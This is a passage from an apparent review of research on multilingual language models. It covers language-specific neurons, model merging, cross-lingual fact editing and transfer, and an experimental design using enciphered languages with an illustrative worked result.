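Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, did test the old skills. They used LAPE, the method based on how often neurons fire, to find neurons for 12 languages with relatively little training text, such as Welsh, Maltese and Nepali. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected between 1,150 and 6,020 neurons per language. For each language, they then trained only the selected neurons' weights, on up to 100 million tokens of text in that language.

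The table shows average scores for Llama. The language tests cover translation, reading and topic classification in the new language. The general tests cover knowledge and common sense in English.

| What they trained | Share of weights | Language tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| The whole model | 100% | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| LoRA on the MLPs | 0.7% | 28.4 | 56.1 |
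| IA³, which only rescales activations | 0.006% | 30.1 | 63.2 |
| Random neurons | 0.2–1% | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Language neurons | 0.2–1% | 33.0 | 63.0 |

Training the language neurons improved the new language and left the general score almost unchanged. Full fine-tuning made the model worse at the language it was learning, probably because the method was badly suited to the data or the settings, so it is not a very informative comparison. Training random neurons is a more useful one. It improved translation nearly as much as training the language neurons did (for translation into English, from 28.8 to 31.0, against 31.4 with the language neurons), but it lowered the general score by more than 4 points. The choice of neurons therefore mattered more for preserving general ability than for learning to translate.

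The view of MLPs as key-value memories suggests why training the selected neurons disturbs old skills less than training random ones. If a neuron is inactive on English text, researchers can change its value without changing how the MLP processes English. A random neuron is more likely to be active on English, so changing its value is more likely to disturb old skills. Gurgurov and colleagues found that, in the later layers, training changed the neurons' values 3 to 5 times as much as their other weights. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the team did not include English in the languages it compared to select neurons, so some of the selected neurons may well have been active on English too.

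The gains also varied by language and task. Llama's average score rose by more than 8 points for Maltese and Estonian but fell by 1.1 for Georgian. Average accuracy on Belebele, the reading test, rose only from 66.5% to 66.8%. Most of the improvement came from translation and topic classification.

### When language neurons do not help

Mondal, Sen and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on each of two tasks in English, then tested them on the same task in other languages. In one of the tasks, XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the attention layers and a LoRA correction limited to the language neurons for English, the target language or both.

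In Llama, none of the three choices changed XNLI accuracy in Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu by more than 0.4 points compared with a model trained without the neuron restriction. Random neurons gave similar results. But the training data contained no Hindi, so the Hindi neurons had little from which to learn better Hindi. Gurgurov and colleagues ran a different experiment, training on text in the new language. If language and task knowledge are separable, language neurons should not help a model learn a task from English examples, because the task skill should be elsewhere.

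Mondal and colleagues also report a result that is harder to reconcile with a clean separation of language and task skill. At test time, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with fixed values. On XQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, replacing the activations of Llama's Chinese neurons with their averages on Chinese Wikipedia text cut the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%. A second score, which gives partial credit, fell from 77.5 to 62.8. The team concluded that these neurons also carry information about the task.

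The damage depended on what the model had to produce. Setting the same kind of neurons to zero lowered Llama's accuracy by at most 1.5 points on XNLI, where the answer is a label, but lowered its share of exact answers in Chinese on XQuAD from 56% to 33%. Part of the loss on XQuAD may therefore come from trouble writing the answer in Chinese rather than trouble finding it.

### Merging models and transferring abilities

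If a model's language components were fully modular, researchers could train several separately and combine them in one model. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, tried this with Qwen2.5-3B. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each translation direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each. They then merged the copies using four methods of combining their weight changes. The table shows average translation scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. It also includes a second experiment with languages the original model already translated better.

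| Direction | Original model | Best merged model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Indian languages into English | 10.8 | 22.1 | 32.6 |
| English into four Indian languages | 2.3 | 3.6 | 18.2 |
| English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian | 19.4 | 20.9 | 24.8 |

Merging worked reasonably well when the models wrote in the same language but kept little of the benefit when they wrote in different ones. The separately trained models used almost the same neurons at nearly the same rates, so training had not put their languages in different parts of the network. Their representations diverged mainly in the last layer. In that layer, the similarity between their representations (measured by CKA) stayed above 0.95 while the models read an English sentence, but fell to between 0.10 and 0.25 while they wrote their different languages.

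Swapping language-specific weights worked better than merging them. Restoring the target language's upper layers in a merged model improved its translations. When Gain and colleagues used a separate LoRA adapter for each language, the adapters scored 18.0 on average, almost as high as fully fine-tuned models, but merging them reduced the score to less than 0.1. This is consistent with several languages using the same late weights in incompatible ways. Gain and colleagues tested only translation, so the merged models may or may not have kept other knowledge.

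In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to restore an ability that specialised training had damaged. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is better at maths than the general Qwen2.5-7B but worse at science questions in languages other than English and Chinese. Jin and colleagues ran both models on the same science questions in nine of those languages. For each language, they found the 1% of output channels (the individual numbers that a weight matrix produces) whose activations differed most between the two models. They then moved the maths model's weights for those channels part of the way towards the general model's, which changed 4.7% of the weights.

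Average science accuracy in the nine languages rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, while maths accuracy in English and Chinese, the team's measure of the old skill, fell only from 88.2% to 87.4%. The general model scored 25.5% on the science questions, so the transfer closed less than a third of the gap. The questions come from GPQA, a difficult test with four options, so 25.5% is about what guessing would give. The maths model's 12.3% is well below that, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. So the gain may reflect a partly restored ability to answer in the expected form, rather than any knowledge of physics or biology.

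Jin and colleagues also describe the channels for different abilities as naturally disentangled. Their figures support this for languages but much less for subjects. The top channels for maths in English and maths in Arabic overlapped by only about 25%, while those for maths and science overlapped by 81% in Arabic and 68% in English.

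## Whether a fact learned in one language is known in another

The fourth premise of the separable world-model hypothesis is that whatever a model learns through one language is available through all of them. The simplest test, asking a trained model the same question in several languages, can't establish this, because a model that names Paris as France's capital in both English and Chinese may have learned the fact twice, from texts in each language. A better test controls which language the model learns the fact from, or changes the fact through one language and checks the others.

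### Inconsistent answers

Models often know a fact in one language and not in another. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, asked models with 7 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "Bach was born in the city of" in 13 languages. On average, the models knew 42.5% of about 35,000 facts in at least one language, but 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. If the models could recall in their best language every fact they knew in any language, they would know about 50% more facts in that language. Luck probably explains part of the gap, because a model tested in 13 languages has 13 chances to guess each fact.

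Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to stop models from relying on facts they had learned separately in more than one language. They took four-option exam questions and translated the question and each option into a random choice of English, French, German, Spanish or Italian. Models rarely see such mixtures in training, so they have to connect what they know across languages. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% in English to 68.6%, and the other 14 models also did worse. However, the models did worst when only the correct option was in a foreign language, and they did better than in English when only one wrong option was in a foreign language. They seem to avoid whichever option looks out of place, which would explain part of the drop.

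The same team fine-tuned models on English questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then asked about the authors in several languages. The models answered best in English. But they had also done best in English before the fine-tuning, when they could know nothing about the authors, so the gap between English and the other languages doesn't measure transfer alone.

### Editing as a test of shared storage

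If one store serves every language, changing a fact through English should change it everywhere. Ifergan and colleagues took 500 facts per language that a model knew and edited each to a false answer, such as a different birthplace for Bach. They used ROME, its successor MEMIT or fine-tuning, and then measured how often an edit carried over:

sharing (English → Chinese) = edits that produce the false answer in both languages / edits that produce it in English

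If 400 English edits work and 40 of them also make the model give the false city in Chinese, sharing is 10%.

When two languages used different scripts, 36% of the facts BLOOM knew in one were also known in the other, but only 8.4% of edits carried over. Languages with the same script shared more, and in Mistral the figures for such pairs were 54.7% and 37.6%. In a version of Mistral with extra Hebrew training, 90% of edits made in Hebrew and 83% of those made in English worked in the language they were made in, but only 10% of the Hebrew edits carried over to English and 6% of the English edits to Hebrew. Ifergan and colleagues conclude that a model can answer consistently across languages without sharing a representation of the fact between them.

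The low figures are weaker evidence for separate stores than they look. ROME edits also fail to carry over to synonyms and reversed sentences within English, so they may fail to carry over to Hebrew for the same reason. The Hebrew test also requires the model to be able to produce the false city's name in Hebrew.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, worked out why edits stop at a language boundary. ROME writes a change r₁ under the key k₁, the pattern of neuron activations at the English name. When the model reads the Chinese name, with key k₂, it receives only a fraction α of that change:

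α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

C is the same matrix as in ROME. In the earlier two-neuron example, a fifth of an edit to France leaked into sentences about Italy, which corresponds to an α of 0.2. That leak was harmful, but an edit to "France" should carry over to 法国, so α between them should be close to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, α between English and German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 at every layer.

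A matching key would not be enough, because the Chinese answer may need a change r₂ that points in a different direction from r₁. This leaves a gap of r₂ − αr₁. If r₁ is (1, 0) and r₂ is (0.5, 1), for example, no value of α can produce the 1 in r₂. Verma and colleagues found that this missing part was large in every model, language and method they tested. Training the model to bring its languages' representations closer together raised α substantially, but edits still carried over only in part.

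After AlphaEdit, a refinement of MEMIT, was used to edit one set of facts in English, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi and 57.9% in Chinese. A model that does not know a fact in a given language might prefer the new answer about half the time, so the Hindi and Chinese figures may reflect very little transfer. Verma and colleagues explain why edits fail, but their analysis does not settle whether the original facts are stored in one place or several.

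### Reasoning transfers better than knowledge

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, separated recalling facts from reasoning with facts that the prompt supplies. They fine-tuned models, mostly in English, on tasks that need no outside knowledge, such as adding two numbers, reordering a list of words or drawing a conclusion from statements about invented people. They then tested the models in nine other languages. Their transfer ratio starts from the share of problems solved in English that the model also solves in the other language, and corrects it for guessing:

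ratio = (share − g) / (1 − g)

Here g is the accuracy expected from guessing. With four options g is 0.25, so a share of 95% gives a ratio of 93%.

For seven of the nine languages, the ratio often exceeded 90%. LLaMA-2 did much worse in Arabic and Hebrew, but versions with extra Hebrew training exceeded 95% in Hebrew. On questions that also required general knowledge, models transferred better the more of the relevant facts the prompt supplied. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that models reason with shared neurons but store knowledge separately for each language. But a single store that is hard to access from some languages would produce the same pattern.

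Reasoning does not always carry over between languages either. The models that Punglia and colleagues tested solved many more maths problems in English than in other languages. *Skill Issue* (2026) distinguishes learning a skill through one language from using an existing skill in a given language. Hu and colleagues tested learning, and the maths problems tested use, so both results can hold. *Skill Issue* also cites evidence that language skills take few parameters, with models of 100 million parameters matching models of 70 billion. Facts take up far more capacity, so storing them once per language wastes much more of it than duplicating grammar does.

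### When representations unify and when they separate

For most finished models, researchers cannot trace which facts appeared in which language in the training data. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, avoided this problem by training transformers with about 2 million parameters on an invented world. Each inhabitant had a city and year of birth and a city and year of death. Two artificial languages described these facts in sentence templates made of random words, and shared only the names, cities and years. Between 0% and 30% of events appeared in both languages, and the rest appeared in only one.

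Nearly all the models could recall a fact in the language they had learned it in, even in a template they had not seen with that fact. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% and was higher when a larger share of events appeared in both languages.

The team compared a model trained with 8% of events in both languages and one trained with 30%, using the activations just before the answer at successive points in training to see when the models diverged. At checkpoint 282, both models grouped sentences by the type of answer, such as city or year. By checkpoint 564, the 8% model had begun to split each group by language. By checkpoint 1,100, it represented a death in Bern more like a death in Stuttgart in the same language than like a death in Bern in the other language. The 30% model moved the opposite way. It eventually represented each city alike in both languages and, unlike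 the 8% model, transferred facts between them perfectly.

Blum and colleagues traced the split to language identity, which a model learns early if it is easy to detect and helps the model predict the text. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than English texts do, so a model that has not yet learned where someone was born can lower its loss by detecting that the text is Spanish. The team tested this by adding the same new events to two copies of a dataset. In one copy, they arranged the languages so that every city was equally common in both languages, and in the other they widened the existing differences. Models trained on the unbalanced copy were the worst at transferring facts between languages.

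The researchers trained models on single characters instead of whole words to vary how easy the language was to detect. Models transferred facts between languages better when both languages were in lower case than when one was in capitals, although the sentences were otherwise the same. More templates per language also improved transfer, but ten times as many events or ten times as much training did not.

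Even when no event appeared in both languages, models recalled birth years across languages 99% of the time, death years 55% and cities about 9%. There were 20 possible birth years, 30 death years and 100 cities. Recall was probably lowest for cities because chance makes some of the 100 much more common in one language, which makes the language a better clue to the city.

The unification score divides the similarity between the two languages' representations of the same facts by the similarity within one language. Across training runs, it had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. A probe for identifying the language from the activations predicted transfer much less well, so a model can apparently share facts between languages even when its activations still show which language is being used.

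The same score worked less well in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. For facts that appear in only some languages' Wikipedias, its predictions of whether the model would answer correctly rated about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Bern" was also the same token in both invented languages, an advantage that English and Chinese lack.

### Counting what a foreign exposure is worth

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, applied this kind of control to ordinary text. They invented 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents, such as advertisements and forum replies, in each language, along with separate multiple-choice questions. The Arabic versions spelled the invented names in Arabic script, so the names shared no tokens with the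 English ones.

The team then trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic web text and mixed in the invented documents. They divided the facts into 16 groups. Each group had its own combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in English and the same choices in Arabic. After training, they fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy in English = c + β_en N_en + β_ar N_ar

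N_en and N_ar are the numbers of exposures to a fact in each language, and each β is the accuracy gained per exposure. The cross-lingual equivalence score compares the two:

score (Arabic → English) = 100 × β_ar / β_en

A value of 100% means that reading a fact in Arabic helps the model answer in English as much as reading it in English does, and 0% means that reading it in Arabic does not help at all.

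For the English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, c was 0.489, β_en was 0.000490 and β_ar was 0.00000312. The line predicts 98% accuracy (0.489 + 0.490) for a fact the model read 1,000 times in English and never in Arabic, and 49% (0.489 + 0.003) for a fact it read 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. The score is 0.64%, so a thousand Arabic documents raised accuracy in English about as much as six English documents did.

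The average over both directions was 0.9%. For English and Russian it was 1.9%, and for an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters it was 5.9%. The small bilingual models predicted English slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, so something other than facts did carry over.

Two remedies hardly helped the small model. Randomly swapping words for their translations during training gave a score of 2.2%. Adding a training objective that pushed matching English and Arabic passages towards similar activations gave 2.5%.

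### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, any of which could block transfer. Gaber and colleagues created two "languages" with identical words, grammar and meaning but different tokens. They made a second copy of the 65,536-token vocabulary and wrote half the training text in it, so that token 17 in the first copy became token 65,553 in the second.

The score was −2.6%. Negative scores come from noise and amount to zero. A model with 7 billion parameters scored −1.5%, and training both copies on the same documents gave −0.1%. Using different tokens was therefore enough to compartmentalise the model's knowledge.

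Matching tokens in the two copies had embeddings with a similarity of 0.012, close to chance. After the team fitted one linear map between the copies, the similarity on held-out tokens rose to 0.560. So the model had learned much the same structure twice without connecting the two. In the Othello network of Chawla and colleagues, two sets of board directions matched after a rotation, but this did not settle whether the network had one store or two. In the model with two copies, the structure matched but facts did not transfer.

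Next, the team tied part of each token's embedding to its twin, so that both copies trained the same numbers:

| Share of each embedding tied | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

Sharing whole tokens also worked, with a score of 59.9% when the copies shared only the most frequent 2%, which make up half of running text. In Hua and colleagues' Othello experiments, four anchor moves similarly aligned the languages. When twin tokens started with identical embeddings that could then change freely, the score was 78.6%, so the embeddings became less alike during training even though they could have stayed identical.

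### Writing Arabic with English words

These results suggested a way to help real languages. Gaber and colleagues replaced every Arabic word with an English dictionary translation but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, producing sentences like "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". If two Arabic words map to "dog", one becomes "dog1", so software can convert the text back exactly. The model trains on English tokens, while users read and write ordinary Arabic.

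This word-wise translation raised the small English–Arabic model's score from 0.9% to 12.6%. The score rose from 5.9% to 12.5% at 7 billion parameters, and from 1.9% to 23.3% for English and Russian. In the worked example, β_ar rose to 0.0000796 and β_en was 0.000444, so a thousand Arabic documents were now worth about 179 English ones. Transfer from English to Arabic was weaker, at 7.3%.

The shared tokens also had to share meanings. The score was 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary and −0.3% when the team wrote Arabic in Latin letters without translating it.

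Most of the barrier remained, perhaps partly because no dictionary contains the invented names. The method transliterates them letter by letter from Arabic, which probably does not reproduce the English spelling, so the model still has to learn that both spellings refer to the same company.

The size of the gains also depends on the straight line. The model learns most from its first few exposures to a fact, and a line misses this. When Gaber and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve instead, it matched the data better and gave much lower scores:

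| Model | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360M | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| With word-wise translation | 12.6% | 0.49% |
| English–Arabic, 7B | 5.9% | 0.09% |
| With word-wise translation | 12.5% | 0.28% |
| Cloned English, 360M, 99.9% tied | 99.0% | 87.7% |

They prefer the line because the curve's parameters can trade off against one another, which makes its score hard to interpret. Under both methods, word-wise translation helps and foreign exposures remain worth very little, but the apparent gain from 360 million to 7 billion parameters disappears under the curve. Each setting was trained only once, and the 95% interval for the small model's 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, which includes the larger model's 5.9%.

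### Common facts and rare facts

These results at first appear to conflict with the patching experiments, in which models seemed to use one representation of "lemon" or "mill" for several languages. The most convincing explanation is that a model can share a concept across languages without sharing facts about a particular thing. It may represent bicycles similarly in English and Arabic but store the link from Cultramive to bicycles under a key that only the English spelling produces. The small values of α that Verma and colleagues measured for distant languages also fit this explanation.

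Frequency also matters. "Lemon" appears very often in many languages, sometimes beside a translation, so a model has plenty of chances to connect the words. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on real facts in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed 500 chosen facts. In the strictest version, they deleted every sentence that mentioned a fact's subject, such as Albert Einstein. The model then had to choose the right answer from five in Persian, where the wrong options were similar to the right one, such as a country's largest city in place of its capital.

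The large majority of the facts the model knew in English did not transfer. Facts about Persian subjects, which are far rarer in English text, transferred at close to the rate of guessing, although facts about the most frequent of these subjects did moderately well. Transfer looked much better when the wrong options were easier, because a model can pick an Iranian birthplace for someone with a Persian name without knowing where in Iran they were born. Oji and colleagues conclude that a fact must be common in the English data to transfer, but that being common is not enough. Their strictest test is severe, since the model never read Einstein's name in Persian and had to recognise it unaided.

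A model that can translate between languages may still not share facts between them. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models on two to eight copies of English and included passages that appeared in one copy and then another. The models learned to translate between copies almost perfectly. With few copies, the translated passages did not improve the models' prediction of ordinary text, as they should have if the models had pooled what they learned from each copy. Prediction did improve with eight copies, but at about a billion parameters this required at least half the training data to be translations. Many of the experiments on shared concepts used translation prompts, so they may have measured a connection that a model can build without pooling the rest of what it knows.

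### Larger models

Model size cannot explain most of the conflict between these findings, because researchers found shared concepts in BLOOM-560M and the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, while facts stayed separate at 7 billion parameters. Larger models might still share more between languages, as Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model suggests.

Howe and Wingate measured how the separation affects training. A model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight copies of English as with one. Every model they tried, up to about a billion parameters, also ended with a higher loss as the number of copies grew. When they trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, the ordinary models did little better than models forced to use separate tokens for each language. They make no claim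 about larger models, but scale had not removed the problem by 2025, when a study they cite found that leading models, answering without written reasoning, consistently failed to recall facts that appeared on Wikipedia in only one language when the question came in another.

### Storing a fact and reaching it

A model may also hold a fact but fail to recall it in some languages. LLaMA2, for example, had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered a Chinese question with "Toronto". In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such facts by exploring prompts across languages. In tests on 17 languages, this improved factual recall and the consistency of answers, and it was a more efficient use of computation than extra effort in the question's own language. The weights did not change, so the models must already have held the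 facts they recovered. Howe and Wingate cite a similar gap within a single language, where leading models could recite a fact in a passage like a Wikipedia article but could not answer a question about it.

Poor access explains why a model fails in one language on a fact it can produce in another. That alone doesn't show whether the model has one store of facts or several, because an English question would also fail to reach a fact in a separate Arabic store. The invented-fact experiments don't settle this either. They measure whether reading a fact in Arabic improves answers in English, and a score near zero would be consistent with either two separate stores or one store whose entries the model can look up only by the name it first read.

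## A full test of the hypothesis, worked through

None of the experiments described so far tests all four premises on one model, but the design below comes close. First, a model that can already answer questions about some facts learns an invented language from text that omits those facts, and is tested on them in that language. Then it learns new facts in English alone and is tested on those in the invented language too. The first part is much like the cipher proposal in the forum comment.

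### Making a language that no model has seen

Modern encryption doesn't work for this purpose because it destroys every pattern in a text, including the link between a noun and its plural. Simple letter substitution keeps the patterns, but language models can often decode it.

In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) made thousands of languages out of French and Latin by replacing 20% to 75% of the alphabet with pairs of letters and the rest with single letters. In one, the French "tuyau" (pipe) becomes "puzuglzu" and its plural "tuyaux" becomes "puzuglzuhe", so the plural rule is kept, with "he" in place of "x". GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro all failed to decipher the resulting languages.

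Those models date from 2024, so a researcher should repeat the check on the model under test. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, used a stricter version, which told models to decipher the text step by step and then translate it, and the models could not do so. Accents also need care, because shuffling letters within a language's own alphabet leaves clues. For example, ą, ć, ę and ł together point to Polish. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, found this problem and fixed it by replacing letters and accents separately, from a pool common to all the languages. Gemma 4 named 64% of the languages from plain text and none after the change.

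French is a convenient base because there is plenty of French text to encipher. Latin is a useful second base, because a result that holds only for French-based languages may depend on the model's knowledge of French. After Marmonier and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on French-based languages, it correctly translated 76% to 98% of test phrases into new French-based languages, depending on the grammar involved, but at most 3% into Latin-based ones.

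### Keeping the facts out of the text

Suppose that one of the facts is Marie Curie's birthplace, Warsaw. Deleting every sentence that mentions both is not enough. Oji and colleagues tested this with their Persian text, using five-option questions with similar wrong answers:

| Training text | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None (English only) | 26.0% |
| Complete Persian text | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 40.0% |
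| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 47.2% |

The last row shows that the model lost accuracy because it lost the facts, not because it had less training text. Deleting whole documents that mention Curie would be safer still. As a final check, the researcher can train a small model from scratch on the cipher text alone. If it answers questions about Curie better than questions about people who don't exist, the text still contains information about her.

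Removing Curie also leaves the model no way to learn her enciphered name. Oji and colleagues tried putting names back in neutral sentences, but accuracy fell to 28.0%, perhaps because the sentences were repetitive. It may be better to add varied sentence pairs, in English and in the cipher, that mention Curie without giving her birthplace. Running the experiment with and without these pairs would show how much the result depends on learning the name.

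### Two worlds with the same structure

The researcher also needs to know how often the model would be right by guessing. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) provides two matching collections of 6,290 documents. One describes real people and places. The other replaces their names with invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Answering questions takes the same chains of reasoning in both, but what a model remembers from training helps only in the first.

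The knowledge advantage is the difference between the two scores. Without the documents, six models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and close to zero on questions about the renamed world. When given the relevant documents, they did at least as well on the renamed world as on the real one, so the renaming had not made the questions harder.

In the cipher experiment, it is better to rename only the subject of each fact. For example, an invented physicist can be born in Warsaw, which the model can learn to spell from the cipher text. If the answer is also invented, such as the capital of an invented country, a wrong answer may mean only that the model can't spell the name in cipher.

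### The procedure

Take a model with 32 layers and 1,000 facts that it knows in English, each with a renamed twin.

1. Train the first four and last four layers, plus the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, on cipher text that omits the facts. Keep the 24 middle layers frozen.
2. Save a copy of the model each time the amount of cipher text doubles, up to about 4 million tokens.
3. Ask each copy three kinds of question in cipher: questions about a passage that contains the answer, questions about the 1,000 old facts, and questions about their renamed twins. The model must answer at once, with no written reasoning.
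4. Freeze the outer layers, and teach 500 of the renamed facts in English by training only the middle ones. Ask about them in cipher. The other 500 measure guessing.

Earlier papers tried versions of the first step. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) froze a whole network except its token embeddings and trained new ones on unlabelled text in a second language. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) found that this works poorly when the starting model is already multilingual, so the design trains whole layers. *ELO* (2026) trained a few layers separately and put them back, but then needed further training of the whole model to make them fit. That would change the middle layers here and spoil the test, so the design trains the layers in place.

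The fourth step freezes the outer layers so that training can't change the English writer instead of the shared store, as it could with Zorvia.

### What each account predicts

The numbers in the next table and the worked result after it are illustrative. They show the percentage of answers that are both correct and in cipher. Suppose the model answers 90% of the old questions correctly in English and 2% of the renamed ones by luck, and that its accuracy on questions about a cipher passage is 80% of its accuracy on questions about an English one. If the model had full access to the old facts in cipher, it should score 2 + 0.8 × (90 − 2), or about 72%. If it answers 85% of the new facts correctly in English after the fourth step, full access to those facts in cipher would give about 68%.

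| Account | Old facts | Old facts, English-specific neurons off | New facts, same kind of question | New facts, different kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable world model | 72 | 72 | 68 | 68 |
| Compartmentalised knowledge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Task-bound knowledge | 72 | 72 | 68 | 2 |
| Dominant internal language (English) | 72 | 2 | 68 | 68 |
| Shared store that new training bypasses | 72 | 72 | 2 | 2 |

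The last row describes a hybrid that the earlier evidence makes plausible. The model would keep what it learned in its original training in a shared store, but fine-tuning would put new facts elsewhere.

### A worked result

Suppose the model does as follows in cipher. In English, it scores 95% on passages, 90% on old facts and 2% on renamed ones.

| Cipher text seen (tokens) | Questions about a passage | Old facts | Renamed facts |
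|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 262,144 | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 76% | 62% | 2% |

The raw score of 62% is hard to interpret, since the model reads cipher worse than English. The useful quantity is the share of its knowledge that it recovers, given how well it can use the language:

recovery = (K_cipher / K_English) ÷ (P_cipher / P_English)

The knowledge advantage, K, is the score on old facts minus the score on renamed ones, and P is the score on passages. For the last row, K_cipher is 62 − 2 = 60 and K_English is 90 − 2 = 88, a ratio of 0.68. The ratio for passages is 76 / 95 = 0.80. Recovery is therefore 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

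The researcher should decide what counts as success before running the experiment. Suppose a recovery above 0.75 supports access to the facts, one below 0.25 counts against it, and anything between is undecided. The recovery for the old facts is above 0.75. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the 62% score is about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain its difference from either 2% or 72%.

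Suppose the model scores 59% on old facts with its English-specific neurons switched off, and 60% with the same number of random neurons switched off. The small difference counts against English as the internal language. Finally, suppose the model scores 14% on the new facts when the question resembles the English training sentences, and 9% when it does not. Recovery in the first case is (12 / 83) / 0.80 = 0.18, which fails, and recovery in the second case is lower.

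The pattern matches the last row of predictions. This would mean that the model could reach its old knowledge through a newly learned language, but that new facts taught in English were mostly accessible only in English. Premise 4 would fail, and the separable world-model hypothesis would be wrong as a whole, although its other premises would have passed a fairly hard test.

### How much text restores the old answers

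Final accuracy doesn't show how recall changed during training. In the worked result, recall rises as reading improves, although the text contains none of the facts. Recovery was already 0.78 at 262,144 tokens. If knowledge were compartmentalised, recall would stay at 2% however well the model learned to read.

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on eight existing constructed languages. The model's scores on languages with invented vocabularies, such as Klingon, stayed low for about the first 16,000 tokens and then rose steeply. Its scores on languages that borrow their words from natural ones, such as Interlingua, started higher and improved smoothly. An enciphered language should behave more like Klingon, so checking the model too early in training would give a misleading result.

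The model will still fail on some old facts in cipher. The researcher can teach it each of these facts in cipher and count the sentences needed. If old facts take 12 sentences on average and renamed ones take 40, that 70% reduction suggests that the model had kept something useful.

Part of the saving could come from familiarity with the name "Curie" or the answer "Warsaw", rather than the link between them. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these possibilities with 576 invented facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model was taught some facts correctly, saw others only as unconnected names and answers, and was taught others with a wrong answer. After further training had partly erased them, it relearned the correctly taught facts faster than the unconnected ones. Facts taught wrongly had no such advantage. Prior learning saved about 18%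 of the training steps needed for completely new facts.

The saving might also show which layers matter. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language, switched them to another, and then retrained them on the first. These models reached 70% accuracy sooner than models that had never learned the first language, but they lost this advantage when the researchers removed their earliest layers.

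### The controls

Training any eight layers might teach the model something useful, so a good result from the outer layers alone would not show that their position matters. The test should therefore repeat the procedure on eight middle layers and on eight randomly chosen layers. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) matches its random controls closely by freezing the same number of weights in each matrix.

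A model could also answer a cipher question by writing out an English translation, solving that and translating the answer back. It would then succeed even if its knowledge were compartmentalised, because the written English would give it access to its English store. Bafna and colleagues found that translating first worked better than solving directly on all three tasks they tried. The main test forbids written reasoning to rule out this route, and a separate run allows it as a baseline. If the model scores 3% without a visible translation and 65% with one, it can read the cipher and knows the facts, but it does not use those facts to answer cipher questions unless it writes out the translation.

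Numbers, punctuation and the layout of a question survive most ciphers, and a model may exploit them. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) compared a consistent cipher with one that changed the same tokens but had no consistent mapping to learn. Any score on the inconsistent version comes from clues outside the language, so only the amount by which the model scores higher on the consistent version counts as learning.

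The test should count an answer only if it is correct and in the right language, as the joint accuracy of Punglia and colleagues does. Averages can hide failures. In one test by Tamo and colleagues, training the last two layers raised average accuracy over six languages from 65.4% to 69.4%, while accuracy in Hindi fell from 49.0% to 27.9%. Their combined score averages accuracy and language fidelity, so a model that always used the right language but got half the answers wrong would still score 75%.

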